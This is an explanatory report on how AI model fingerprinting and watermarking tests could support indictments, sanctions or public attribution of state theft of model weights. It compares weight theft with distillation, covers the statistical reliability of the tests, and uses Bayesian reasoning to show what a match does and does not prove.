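# Model fingerprint evidence in indictments, sanctions and public attribution of state theft

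## Model theft, fingerprints and government responses: the basics

A model fingerprint is a trait of an AI model's weights or behaviour that an examiner can use to recognise other models derived from it. Researchers devised fingerprints mainly for ownership disputes between developers, but they could also help a government show that a foreign company or intelligence service copied a model and is running the copy under another name. A government convinced of such a theft can charge the people involved with a crime, restrict exports to the company, freeze its assets, or join its allies in publicly naming the state responsible. All of these steps call for more evidence than a fingerprint can supply. Most of the American accusations against Chinese AI companies in 2026 concern distillation, which does not involve copying weights.

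### Model weights and the value of a copy

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a huge collection of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and modify it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the know-how behind a model, which is scattered across code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. Because weights are a discrete digital object, a company can keep them on a few secure servers, but a thief who gets in can steal all of them.

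Stealing a model's weights spares the thief the cost of training it. In an earlier study of how to secure weights, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those figures are old, but RAND's comparison still holds. Producing equivalent weights takes computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements, while using a stolen copy takes only enough computing power to run it and knowledge of the model's architecture (the layout into which the weights fit), which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, the $78 million spent training GPT-4 would buy at least 15 trillion tokens of output from a stolen copy.

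The owner also loses control over how the model is used. A company that sells access to its model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it cannot do any of this with a copy in somebody else's data centre.

### Weight theft and distillation

Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights. One well-documented case had no apparent connection to any state. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and people who tried it noticed how well it performed. Its name and prompt format suggested that it came from Mistral, a French AI company. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open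 source AI model*. Mensch responded mildly, commenting under the post that the poster "might consider attribution", but anyone who had downloaded the files now had the model. RAND cited this leak and the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA when it counted at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of leading models.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, without access to its weights. The developer of the "student" model sends the "teacher" model many questions, collects the answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. This is often legitimate, as when a company makes a small, cheap model from a large one it owns. The disputed kind uses a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000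 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax ran the largest of these campaigns, with more than 13 million exchanges aimed at Claude's skill in programming and using software tools, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article that argues for sanctions. By that account, the companies obtained a large amount of Claude's output but not the model itself.

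A stolen copy does everything the original does from the first day, while a student model picks up some of the teacher's abilities. Even Just Security, which wants the government to act, concedes that outsiders have trouble measuring how much any one campaign gained. Copied weights also look like the kind of confidential file that trade-secret law ordinarily protects, but it is an open question whether answers that a company sells to its customers can be trade secrets.

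Public statements tend to blur the distinction between distilling a model and stealing its weights. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, has spoken of "theft via distillation". In July 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the administration would investigate whether Chinese models were "distilled from American models", and that it could impose sanctions if it found them "stealing from US companies". Neither man was describing a theft of weights, though a casual listener might think so. Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, quotes both men, along with experts who called such claims groundless.

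### Fingerprints and watermarks

Recognising stolen weights can require a special method because a thief can easily change them. Unaltered weights would match the original file exactly. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) lists the common ways to change weights: fine-tuning (further training on new material), pruning (removing some of the weights), quantisation (storing the numbers less precisely, as in the leaked Mistral copy) and permutation (shuffling the numbers in a way that leaves the model's answers intact).

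A useful fingerprint has to survive such changes to a model. In *SELF*, for example, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) calculate, from a model's weights, quantities that shuffling cannot alter and light modification alters only a little. Very similar values in two models are evidence that one derives from the other. Because this method needs the weights of both models, it is a "white-box" test in the usual terminology, which *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) also follows. In a "black-box" test, the examiner studies the suspect model's replies to chosen prompts, without access to its internals.

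Access is a practical problem when the suspect model belongs to a foreign company. Zhang and colleagues imagine a trusted third party who gets temporary access to both sets of weights during an investigation. A Chinese company facing American accusations seems unlikely to agree to that. If the company has published its weights, as several Chinese developers do, anybody can download and test them. If it only offers the model as an online service, outside investigators can only test how the model behaves.

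A watermark, by contrast, is a mark deliberately added to a model or its outputs to make them recognisable later. The owner has to add it before a leak, and doing so may reduce the model's performance, whereas a fingerprint can be taken even after a model has leaked. Mensch described the leaked Mistral copy as watermarked, though VentureBeat did not report that the company had found the leaker through the watermark.

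Weight fingerprints can help detect stolen weights but not training on a model's answers, because they test for derivation, meaning whether a model started from an earlier model's weights. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) defines a suspect model as derived if its developer produced it by further processing the base model, such as through additional training or quantisation, and as unrelated if the developer trained it independently from scratch. Under that definition, a model that started from random weights and was trained on ten million of Claude's answers is unrelated to Claude. Even a flawless test of weight ancestry should report no match for it, although its developer could have done everything that Anthropic alleges.

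Conversely, suppose the same developer had started from weights another company had published and then trained on Claude's answers. A fingerprint test would correctly link the new model to the published one but show no sign of Claude.

Behavioural tests distinguish copied models from distilled ones less clearly, because a student model is trained to imitate its teacher's behaviour. An examiner with only a behavioural match would want a further check before calling the suspect a copy. Watermarks can help in both cases. A mark in the weights can expose copied weights, and a mark in the outputs could in principle expose distillation if the student picked up enough of it from the answers.

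"Fingerprinting" also has a looser meaning. Just Security reports that Anthropic uses "behavioral fingerprinting" against distillation, meaning that it looks for suspicious patterns in customers' requests. This identifies accounts rather than comparing one model with another, and a company could do it without examining a Chinese model.

### What governments can do about it

An indictment is a formal criminal charge against named people or companies. It exposes them to arrest, trial and punishment if they come within reach of American courts, but a suspect who stays in China can generally avoid this.

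The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports require a licence. For an AI company, the main consequence of being listed is likely to be losing lawful access to advanced American chips, particularly if the department presumes it will refuse licences.

The US Treasury places a person or company under sanctions by issuing a designation. Full "blocking" sanctions freeze whatever the target owns within US jurisdiction and forbid Americans to do business with the target.

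Public attribution is a government's open statement that a named actor or state carried out an operation. In a joint attribution, several governments make the accusation together. Public attribution carries no legal penalty, but it does some damage to the target's reputation and may make it easier for the accusing governments to agree on stronger measures later.

These tools differ in the proof they require as well as in their effects. A jury must find guilt beyond reasonable doubt to convict, while the Commerce Department needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

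### The three claims in an accusation of state theft

Anyone who accuses a state of stealing an AI model makes three claims: that the suspect model derives from the victim's, that somebody stole the copy, and that a state is responsible. These claims are easy to confuse, but real cases show that some can easily be true without the others.

According to Mensch, Mistral had retrained the leaked model from Llama 2, which Meta had made available for others to build on. A fingerprint test comparing miqu-1-70b with Llama 2 might well find a correct match even though nothing had been stolen from Meta. A comparison with Mistral's original should also match, and in that case the copying was unauthorised, though the culprit was a customer's employee rather than a state.

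In the case of Linwei Ding, by contrast, prosecutors had no suspect model to compare. Ding is a former Google engineer whom a San Francisco jury convicted in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists secrets about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, but no model weights. The proof of theft was that Ding had uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account. To connect the theft with China, prosecutors showed the jury his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help the country reach an international level of computing infrastructure. This does not fully establish the third claim, because prosecutors showed that Ding meant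 to benefit entities the Chinese government controls, but not that the government sent him.

A fingerprint is direct evidence only for the first claim. It can support the second indirectly, because a match is hard to explain innocently if the victim never released the model or licensed it to anyone. But the comparison would give the same result whether someone hacked a server or an employee carried the weights out, and it doesn't show who gave the order. Investigators have to establish those things from other evidence, such as network logs, payment records, witnesses and intelligence.

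A limited search of news coverage in early December 2026 found no government that had publicly used a weight fingerprint to attribute a theft of weights. The search may have missed a case, and an intelligence agency could hold such a result without publishing it. The nearest government attribution it found is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The accusation is of distillation, which does not require copying weights. The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government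 awareness", but awareness does not establish that the government ordered or ran the campaigns.

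## How fingerprint tests show that one model derives from another

Every fingerprint test compares two models and gives a number, and someone has to decide what number counts as a match. In the best case the number is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the two models were unrelated. More often it is a similarity score, which researchers compare with a threshold they chose after looking at examples. A similarity score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 per cent chance of copying. The best guide to the score's reliability is the test's false positive rate, the share of unrelated models that the test wrongly reports as derived. That rate depends heavily on which models the researchers tried.

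### The permutation test on weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents the test with the firmest statistical basis. A model's weights are random numbers before training, and a copy shares the original's random start however much its new owner has retrained it. The test therefore checks whether two models had independent random starts. By the paper's definition, models with separate starts are independent even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs.

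The test relies on the order of a model's hidden units, the small processing elements that make up each layer of a language model by the thousands. This order doesn't affect the model's answers. If someone swaps the 5th unit with the 900th, together with their connections, the model answers as before. The order results from the random values the model starts with before training, so there is no reason for two independently trained models to share it. A fine-tuned copy, however, usually keeps the order of the original.

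An examiner needs the weights of both models, which must have the same architecture. The examiner first calculates how similar the two sets of weights are, number by number. Then the examiner makes T copies of the first model, puts the hidden units of each copy in a random order, and calculates how similar each copy is to the second model. The p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (T + 1)

where k is the number of shuffled copies that resemble the second model at least as closely as the unshuffled original does. Suppose the examiner makes 99 copies and the original beats them all. Then k is 0 and p is 1/100. For unrelated models the original order is just one more shuffle, equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would come first only one time in a hundred.

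Reaching a small p-value this way takes many shuffles, about a million for a p-value of one in a million. A faster version pairs the units in each layer of the first model with their closest counterparts in the second, then uses Spearman's correlation, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, to check how closely the pairing follows the original order. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is random and the correlation has a known distribution, so the test can calculate a p-value directly, without making shuffled copies. It then combines the p-values of all L layers by Fisher's method, which compares −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L) with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom.

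For related models, the combined p-values fell below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, roughly the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic handles. The chance of a mistake is far higher than that, because a file could be mislabelled or the program could have a bug. A p-value is also not the probability that the models are unrelated, which depends partly on how plausible the copying was before the test.

The p-value from shuffling is exact if the random starting weights and the training method both favoured no unit over another. For training, this means that shuffling the units beforehand would have had the same effect as shuffling them afterwards. Common training algorithms meet this condition, but one that set each unit's learning speed by its position would not. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, needs an extended version of the proof.

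Both conditions apply only to the first model. An American developer that tests its own model against a Chinese one therefore has to vouch for its own training but doesn't have to assume anything about the other company's. This helps an accuser, who has records of its own training but probably none of the other company's.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the architecture of the 7-billion-parameter Llama (a parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights). Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test found all of them. The related models included Llemma, a mathematical model which its developers had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. They also compared miqu-1-70b, the leaked Mistral model, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The p-value was again below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, while two other models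 of the same architecture gave 0.57 and 0.54. This supports Mensch's account of the model's origin.

The researchers checked whether two models that learned from the same data in the same way would cause a false alarm. They trained a pair that differed only in the random starting weights and the order of the training data, and ran four tests at each of four stages of training. The lowest p-value was 0.027, which is unremarkable among 16 tests.

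A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one, because the exact test misses a copy whose units have been reordered and cannot compare models of different shapes. For those cases, Zhu and colleagues offer a second test, which pairs up the units in two different ways and checks whether the pairings agree. They have not proved that its output is a true p-value, but it behaved like one. Results for 141 unrelated pairs of models were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, and results for all the related pairs were close to zero. The test could also identify which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had kept when it cut the model down to make Llama 3.2 3B.

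Neither test shows which model came first or whether one derives from the other. Two models will match if separate companies built them from the same published model. An examiner would have to compare both with the public models they might have started from before treating a match as a sign of copying.

### Similarity scores from weights and internal activity

Other researchers summarise each model in a short list of numbers and measure how far apart the lists are. *SELF*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses two grids of weights, the query and key matrices, from each of a model's first eight layers. For each layer, the method multiplies the two matrices in two different ways. It takes the 256 largest singular values of one product, which measure how strongly it stretches space in different directions, and the 256 largest eigenvalues of the other, which are related quantities. This gives a fingerprint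 of 4,096 numbers. An examiner adds up the differences between two models' fingerprints and declares a match if the total is below 24.

This total is a distance, with no probability attached. In their first experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared two target models with known relatives and with ten independently trained models. The relatives all scored below 21 and the unrelated models above 34, so the researchers set the threshold between those values. The gap later narrowed when a version of Llama 2 that had lost most of its weights to pruning scored 23.25, just low enough to count as a match.

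*SELF* also tested three models that DeepSeek had made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its own R1. All three matched the models whose weights DeepSeek had started from, with distances below 5. The test did not compare them with R1, the teacher, so these matches do not show that the method can detect distillation.

An October 2026 method produces an even smaller fingerprint of eight numbers. In *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate the singular values of one weight matrix in each layer and reduce them to a single figure, which is low if a few values dominate and high if they are more even. They then average these figures within each of eight successive groups of layers. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their lists of eight averages,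 from 0 to 1.

In a first test on 29 pairs of models, no related pair scored below 0.91 and no unrelated pair scored above 0.23. On a larger set of 120 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 caught 90 per cent of the related pairs but also flagged 4 of the 90 unrelated ones (4.44 per cent). At that rate, an investigator who screened 500 unrelated models would get about 22 false matches. He and colleagues list accidental matches in large collections of models as a matter for further study. A similarity score between weights also set off the dispute over Huawei's Pangu model.

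*From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, also from October 2026, describes a test that requires running the suspect model and recording its internal activity. The examiner gives both models the same 200 pieces of text, which the owner keeps private. As a model processes a text, each layer changes an internal list of numbers. The examiner records how large the change is at each layer, how it compares with the change at the previous layer, and how far the list has moved from its starting point. Two models match if these records have an average similarity of at least 0.5, a threshold the researchers took from earlier work.

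One fingerprint test, run on 56 models from seven families, made no errors on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. The unrelated pairs are weaker evidence than 672 independent pairs would be, because they all come from the same seven families. Seven families form only 21 pairs of families, and if two unrelated families happened to resemble each other, the resemblance would show up in dozens of model pairs.

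In the same experiment, three older methods that compare internal activity directly wrongly flagged 100, 97.9 and 71.4 per cent of unrelated pairs at the threshold of 0.5. The researchers found that the usual similarity formula was statistically biased and that models trained on similar text develop similar internal representations. With 200 samples and 8,192 measurements per sample, the formula gave 0.976 for two sets of pure random noise. Correcting it removed only the bias. A higher threshold would have helped the older methods somewhat, but even after the correction one model was more similar to an unrelated model than to its own fine-tuned version.

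### Tests through an interface

One simple black-box test is Model Provenance Testing, a 2025 method by Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena. The examiner sends both models many random prompts and counts how often they continue with the same token. Unrelated models also agree often, because many sentences have an obvious next word. The examiner therefore compares the count with the agreement of independently trained control models, so the result depends on the choice of controls.

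*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* replaces the random prompts with optimised ones. Its method, LLMPrint, takes a pair of words and searches for a string of text after which the original model slightly favours one of them as its next word. The preference is weak enough that an unrelated model could easily favour the other. With full access to the original, the examiner prepares about 300 such prompts, then checks how many of the preferences the suspect model shares. If the suspect's service reveals next-word probabilities, one request per prompt is enough. If it returns only text, the examiner repeats each prompt about 100 times and counts how often each word appears, which takes about 30,000 requests in total.

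To set the threshold, the examiner runs the prompts on some unrelated models and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their agreement with the original. The suspect's agreement must exceed μ + zσ, where a higher z makes the test stricter. This threshold would translate into a probability if unrelated models' agreement scores followed a bell curve and the examiner's sample represented those models well. Neither is certain, so the threshold is better calibrated than a round number like 0.5 but doesn't give an exact p-value.

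The tests covered five original models, with 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantised suspects. With access to probabilities, LLMPrint detected between 87.5 and 96.7 per cent of the derived models, depending on the original and the kind of change, and its false positive rate never exceeded 0.6 per cent. With text alone, it detected between 81.2 and 98.4 per cent, with a false positive rate of at most 1.5 per cent. For each original, the unrelated models were all descendants of the other four, a narrow sample of the world's models.

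In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) select 40 multiple-choice questions from a public exam set of 3,000. The original model consistently gets these questions wrong, choosing answers that an unrelated model rarely gives. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of derivation than shared correct answers, just as they are when a teacher suspects pupils of copying. The examiner puts each question to the suspect model four times, with the options in a different order each time. The score is the share of the 160 replies that repeat the original's mistake.

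In one example, the fine-tuned version of a Qwen model repeated 39 of the 40 answers, while an unrelated Qwen model repeated 10, about what blind guessing among four options would produce. Over 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8 per cent of derived models at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unrelated ones. The researchers set that threshold using the same 770 pairs, so the false positive rate might differ for new models. They warn against using the score as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

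Zhang, Safronov and Martin also ran the two earlier methods on their own benchmark. At the same 1 per cent false positive rate, Model Provenance Testing detected 19.4 per cent of derived models and LLMPrint 7.1 per cent. Much of this poor performance seems to come from a difference in formatting. The researchers had taken some fingerprints from raw text prompts, whereas many of the suspect models received prompts in a chat format. When all the prompts were raw text, Model Provenance Testing ranked related pairs above unrelated ones slightly more reliably than Stemma did.

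Researchers rarely get the best results from their competitors' methods, so the 7.1 per cent figure does not prove that LLMPrint fails. An accused company's lawyers would still quote it. A prosecutor relying on a behavioural test would need new error rates, measured on models similar to the suspect model and through the same kind of interface.

They would also need to deal with distillation, since a student model could pick up its teacher's word preferences and mistakes. In a case against a company already accused of distillation, the relevant error rate is how often the test would mistake such a student for a copy. Testing only independently developed models does not measure that rate.

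### Two guarantees and what they cover

Screening many models at once also makes a false match more likely. If a test has a 1 per cent false positive rate and its errors are independent, comparing a suspect model with 50 unrelated candidates gives about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false match. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* addresses this problem by testing all the candidates together.

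The method measures how far the suspect's answers are from those of each candidate and tests whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. It shuffles each prompt's distances among the candidates many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce an equally extreme result. If this happens rarely enough, the method moves the closest candidate to the list of suspected ancestors and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate is closer than chance would explain.

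The researchers prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the list will contain every true ancestor with probability at least 1 − α, where α is an error rate that the user chooses. They tested this on 455 models of up to 3 billion parameters, with 100,000 prompts. With α at 5 per cent and two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both ancestors 96 per cent of the time and averaged 2.1 names.

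This guarantee limits the chance of missing an ancestor, but not the chance of wrongly listing a model that an accused company never used, which is the error the company cares about. The statistical test behind the list starts by assuming that all candidates are equally distant from the suspect, but unrelated models could differ in distance for innocent reasons, such as similar training data. In a trial with 100 derived and 100 independent models, precision (the share of the method's accusations that were correct) stayed above 97 per cent, though this could change with other models.

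*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with a guarantee against false accusations. The test relies on the fact that language models tend to remember text better if it appeared late in their training. Suppose a developer shuffled its training data at random and recorded the order. An examiner can then prompt the suspect model to estimate the probability it assigns to each of the developer's training texts. If texts from late in the developer's training get systematically higher probabilities, the suspect model must be connected with that training run, because the probabilities from an unrelated model would not depend on the random order. As in the permutation test, the randomness comes from the accuser's own process, so the p-value is valid whatever the training data contain.

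The researchers tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases the p-value was about one in a hundred million or lower. This is the most persuasive kind of result available to an accuser who can reach the suspect model only through an interface. But the test requires the full training data and their order, so the owner of a secret model would have to show some of its most sensitive records to anyone checking the claim.

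A low p-value counts only against the hypothesis that the suspect model has no connection with the developer's training run. A student trained on the answers of the developer's model does have such a connection. Experiments would have to establish whether a trace of the data order survives distillation, but the logic of the test does not exclude such a student, whereas Zhu and colleagues' definition does.

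### Marks embedded in advance

A developer who fears theft can train a secret into the model beforehand. Xu and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Zhu and colleagues, fine-tune a model on a secret random string. The owner then sends the first part of the string to a suspect model and checks whether it supplies the rest. The test works through an ordinary interface and takes very few requests.

If the owner picked the secret at random, the probability of a false match is easy to calculate. An unrelated model has a one in a hundred million chance of producing a particular random eight-digit number. If the suspect model answers three secret prompts with the correct three numbers, coincidence can be ruled out. To convince outsiders, the owner must also prove that it chose the prompts and answers before it examined the suspect, since otherwise it could have forged the claim.

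A thief who runs the model could alter its replies. iSeal, a 2025 scheme, is designed for this situation. It puts identifying features into both the model and an external module that acts as a key, and it accepts replies that are close enough to the expected ones. Accepting imperfect replies makes the fingerprint harder to lose, but the result is again a similarity score with a threshold, and someone has to measure the false positive rate at that threshold.

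A company can also mark its model's text by nudging the choice of words so that the output carries a statistical pattern. Zhu and colleagues point out that this is no use for models with published weights, because whoever runs the model also controls how it picks its words. It is no use against a thief with stolen weights for the same reason. A model trained on another model's answers can learn the pattern from them, but research that Zhu and colleagues cite found that further fine-tuning tends to wear it away.

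### How much later changes weaken a match

Two of the weight-based studies measured the effects of fine-tuning and pruning using the same descendants of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, so their results can be roughly compared. The quantisation figures come from different models.

| Change to the model | *SELF* distance (match if below 24) | Trajectory similarity (match if 0.5 or more) |
|---|---|---|
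| Fine-tuning on 370 million tokens | 0.86 | 0.9998 |
| Further training on 500 billion tokens | 12.66 | 0.9993 |
| Pruning to 2.7 billion parameters | 11.05 | 0.91 |
| Pruning to 1.3 billion parameters | 23.25 | 0.88 |
| Quantisation | 0.004 to 0.016 | 0.88 on average |

Ordinary fine-tuning barely affects either score. Very long further training moves the *SELF* fingerprint about halfway to its threshold, and heavy pruning moves it nearly to the threshold. Quantisation barely changes the *SELF* fingerprint, but it noticeably affects the trajectory test and the method of He and colleagues. Under that method, two quantised models scored 0.93 and 0.91, compared with nearly 1 for most fine-tuned models. Merging, or blending the weights of several models, lowered the trajectory similarity to about 0.81.

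Some older tests do much worse. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* includes two that gave real derivatives such low similarity scores that an examiner relying on either test would have cleared them. The score from the test that compares weights directly fell to about 0.02 or 0.03 after pruning. The other test, which uses a few combinations of weights, gave a score of 0.02 between Llama 2 and a descendant trained on 500 billion more tokens.

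Behavioural tests become less reliable when a model's behaviour changes a lot. The fine-tuned models that LLMPrint missed had generally become worse at standard benchmarks, by about 20 per cent for those derived from Mistral. This partly reassures owners, because a thief wants a copy that still works well. But a thief with the resources of a state could retrain the model until it both behaves differently and performs well.

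### What each level of access allows

If the suspect's weights are public, the owner of a secret American model could run any of the weight comparisons itself without sharing its weights, but outsiders could not repeat the test. The exact permutation test requires both models to have the same architecture, so it suits a lightly modified copy. If someone has restructured the copy, the examiner would have to use a test without an exact guarantee.

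Model size is another reason for caution. Except for Zhu and colleagues' comparisons at 70 billion parameters, the error rates above come from models with at most 20 billion. The trajectory researchers calculated how much storage a fingerprint of the trillion-parameter Chinese model Kimi K2 would take, but they tested accuracy only on models of up to 14 billion. The mathematics of the permutation test doesn't depend on size, but thresholds like 24 or 0.5 might well need adjusting for trillion-parameter models.

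When the examiner can reach a model only through an interface, the test depends on the accused company cooperating, or at least not noticing. Stemma needs about 160 requests, while LLMPrint needs 30,000 when it has no access to probabilities. The provider can block the examiner's account or switch to another model partway through. A hidden instruction or content filter may also change the answers, although in a separate trial with varied instructions and settings, Stemma still caught 93.5 per cent of derived models at a 1 per cent false positive rate. A mark embedded by the owner before the theft would be the best option. Without one, a behavioural match is a good reason to ask for the weights. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* says such tools typically serve as a first screening before more intensive checks.

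If the thief never releases the model, there is usually nothing to test. Kuditipudi and colleagues have a version of their test that needs only text the suspect model has produced, which could help if investigators obtained enough of that text and knew where it came from. The thief might also make a smaller model from the stolen one and publish that, and a weight comparison could then link the two, as it linked Llama 3.2 to Llama 3.1. But an intelligence service that runs a stolen model on its own computers, for its own analysts, has no need to publish either model. Investigators would then have to obtain the model file or make their case from evidence of the theft.

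## What a match leaves unproved: theft, the thief and the state

If investigators compare a suspect model with a secret American one and get a match, they still have to work out how likely the match is to be correct. If it is, they have to ask whether anyone stole the weights, who did, and whether a state was behind the theft.

### Why a p-value is not the probability of innocence

A p-value of one in a thousand means that an unrelated model would give a result this strong one time in a thousand. Reading it as the probability that the suspect model is unrelated is a mistake that lawyers and statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy. The two probabilities can be very different, like the share of professional basketball players who are tall and the share of tall people who play professionally.

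The mistake can do harm in court. In 1999 a jury wrongly convicted Sally Clark, an English solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons. A paediatrician had testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. A listener could easily take that for the chance that she was innocent. But mothers very rarely murder two babies either, so the useful question was which explanation was more probable.

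Research on model fingerprints sometimes comes close to the same mistake. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* proposes using a p-value as a "Non-Infringement Score", with higher scores meaning that a model is less likely to be a copy. In its tests, the average score was above 0.85 when none of the candidate source models was a true ancestor, and close to zero when at least one was. But a score of 0.85 does not mean an 85 per cent chance of innocence. The score also covers only the listed candidates, so a model stolen from an unlisted developer could still score very high.

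To get from a test result to the probability of copying, investigators need Bayes' rule. Its simplest form uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds, judged before the test, that the suspect model derives from the victim's, and the posterior odds are those odds updated with the test result. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the match is if the suspect is derived than if it is unrelated. For a test that reports only "match" or "no match", the likelihood ratio of a match equals the detection rate divided by the false positive rate.

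Imagine that investigators screen 500 models, one of which is a stolen copy. Before the test, the odds that any particular model is the copy are 1 to 499. The test detects 95 per cent of copies and has a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.001, or 950. For a model that matches, the posterior odds are

(1/499) × 950 ≈ 1.9

Odds of 1.9 to 1 mean that a match has about a 66 per cent chance of being correct. Counting matches gives the same answer, because the screening produces on average 0.95 correct matches and 0.499 false ones, so about a third of matches point to an unrelated model. If the false positive rate is one in a million, the likelihood ratio rises to 950,000, the posterior odds are about 1,900 to 1, and a match is correct about 99.95 per cent of the time.

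The answer also depends on what investigators knew beforehand, so the table repeats the calculation for three prior probabilities. A prior of 1 in 5,000 would suit investigators who think there is a 10 per cent chance that any of the 500 models is a copy. A prior of 1 in 2 might suit a company already strongly suspected because of a break-in. The first row uses the detection and false positive rates of Stemma, the multiple-choice test by Zhang and colleagues.

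| Detection rate and false positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Prior 1 in 5,000 | Prior 1 in 500 | Prior 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87.8%, 1 in 100 | 88 | 1.7% | 15% | 98.9% |
| 95%, 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 16% | 66% | 99.9% |
| 95%, 1 in a million | 950,000 | 99.5% | 99.95% | 99.9999% |

A behavioural match is weak evidence if it was found by searching hundreds of models, but quite strong if the model belongs to a company already caught inside the victim's network.

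Very low false positive rates are hard to demonstrate by experiment. If a test makes no errors on n independent pairs of unrelated models, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its false positive rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million independent pairs, far more than anyone could assemble from existing models. A figure that low has to come from mathematics, as it does for the permutation test or a randomly chosen secret mark.

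Human error also limits how certain a match can be. If examiners mix up files and produce a false match once in every 10,000 comparisons, the 99.95 per cent in the screening example falls to about 95 per cent, however good the mathematics. Repeating the test on freshly obtained files, preferably in another laboratory, would catch most such mistakes.

Some high similarity scores provide almost no evidence. On 1 January 2026 the chief executive of an AI company alleged on LinkedIn that Solar Open 100B, from the Korean company Upstage, derived from GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He had found a similarity of 96.8 per cent in parts of the LayerNorm parameters, a small group of weights that keep the numbers inside a model within a suitable range. The allegation was serious because Upstage was competing in a government programme that required companies to train their models from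 scratch.

Upstage's chief executive replied that these parameters look alike in any two language models, and compared the finding to noticing that two English dictionaries are similar. If he was right, the score was about as probable for unrelated models as for related ones, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Upstage also opened its training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to about 70 people from industry and government, according to Digital Today. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the accuser apologised on 3 January and admitted that he had gone public before cross-checking.

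### How DNA experts report a match

DNA experts face the same problem, so they report a likelihood ratio and leave the court to combine it with the other evidence. According to *What is the best way to present LRs* (2025), a review of research on how people understand likelihood ratios, the vast majority of experts in forensic inference consider this the logically correct approach. The review also concluded that existing studies do not show how best to explain these ratios to laypeople.

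SWGDAM (2025), a group of forensic scientists from the United States and Canada who advise the FBI on DNA testing, gives model wording for DNA reports. In one example, the results are 23 billion times more likely if the DNA came from Smith and an unknown person than if it came from two unknown people. The expert doesn't say how likely it is that Smith left the DNA, let alone committed the crime. A European guideline summarised by NIST, the American standards institute, likewise tells experts to assess the value of the findings and not to give an opinion on the competing claims.

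An examiner of AI models could follow the same practice and testify that a match is 950 times more probable if the suspect derives from the victim's model than if it is unrelated. On SWGDAM's scale, a ratio of 950 gives "moderate support", 950,000 gives "strong support", and Stemma's 88 gives only "limited support". The scale is meant for DNA, so these labels are a rough guide. SWGDAM also excludes database searches from its guidelines, which is a reason for caution in applying them when investigators found the suspect by screening hundreds of models.

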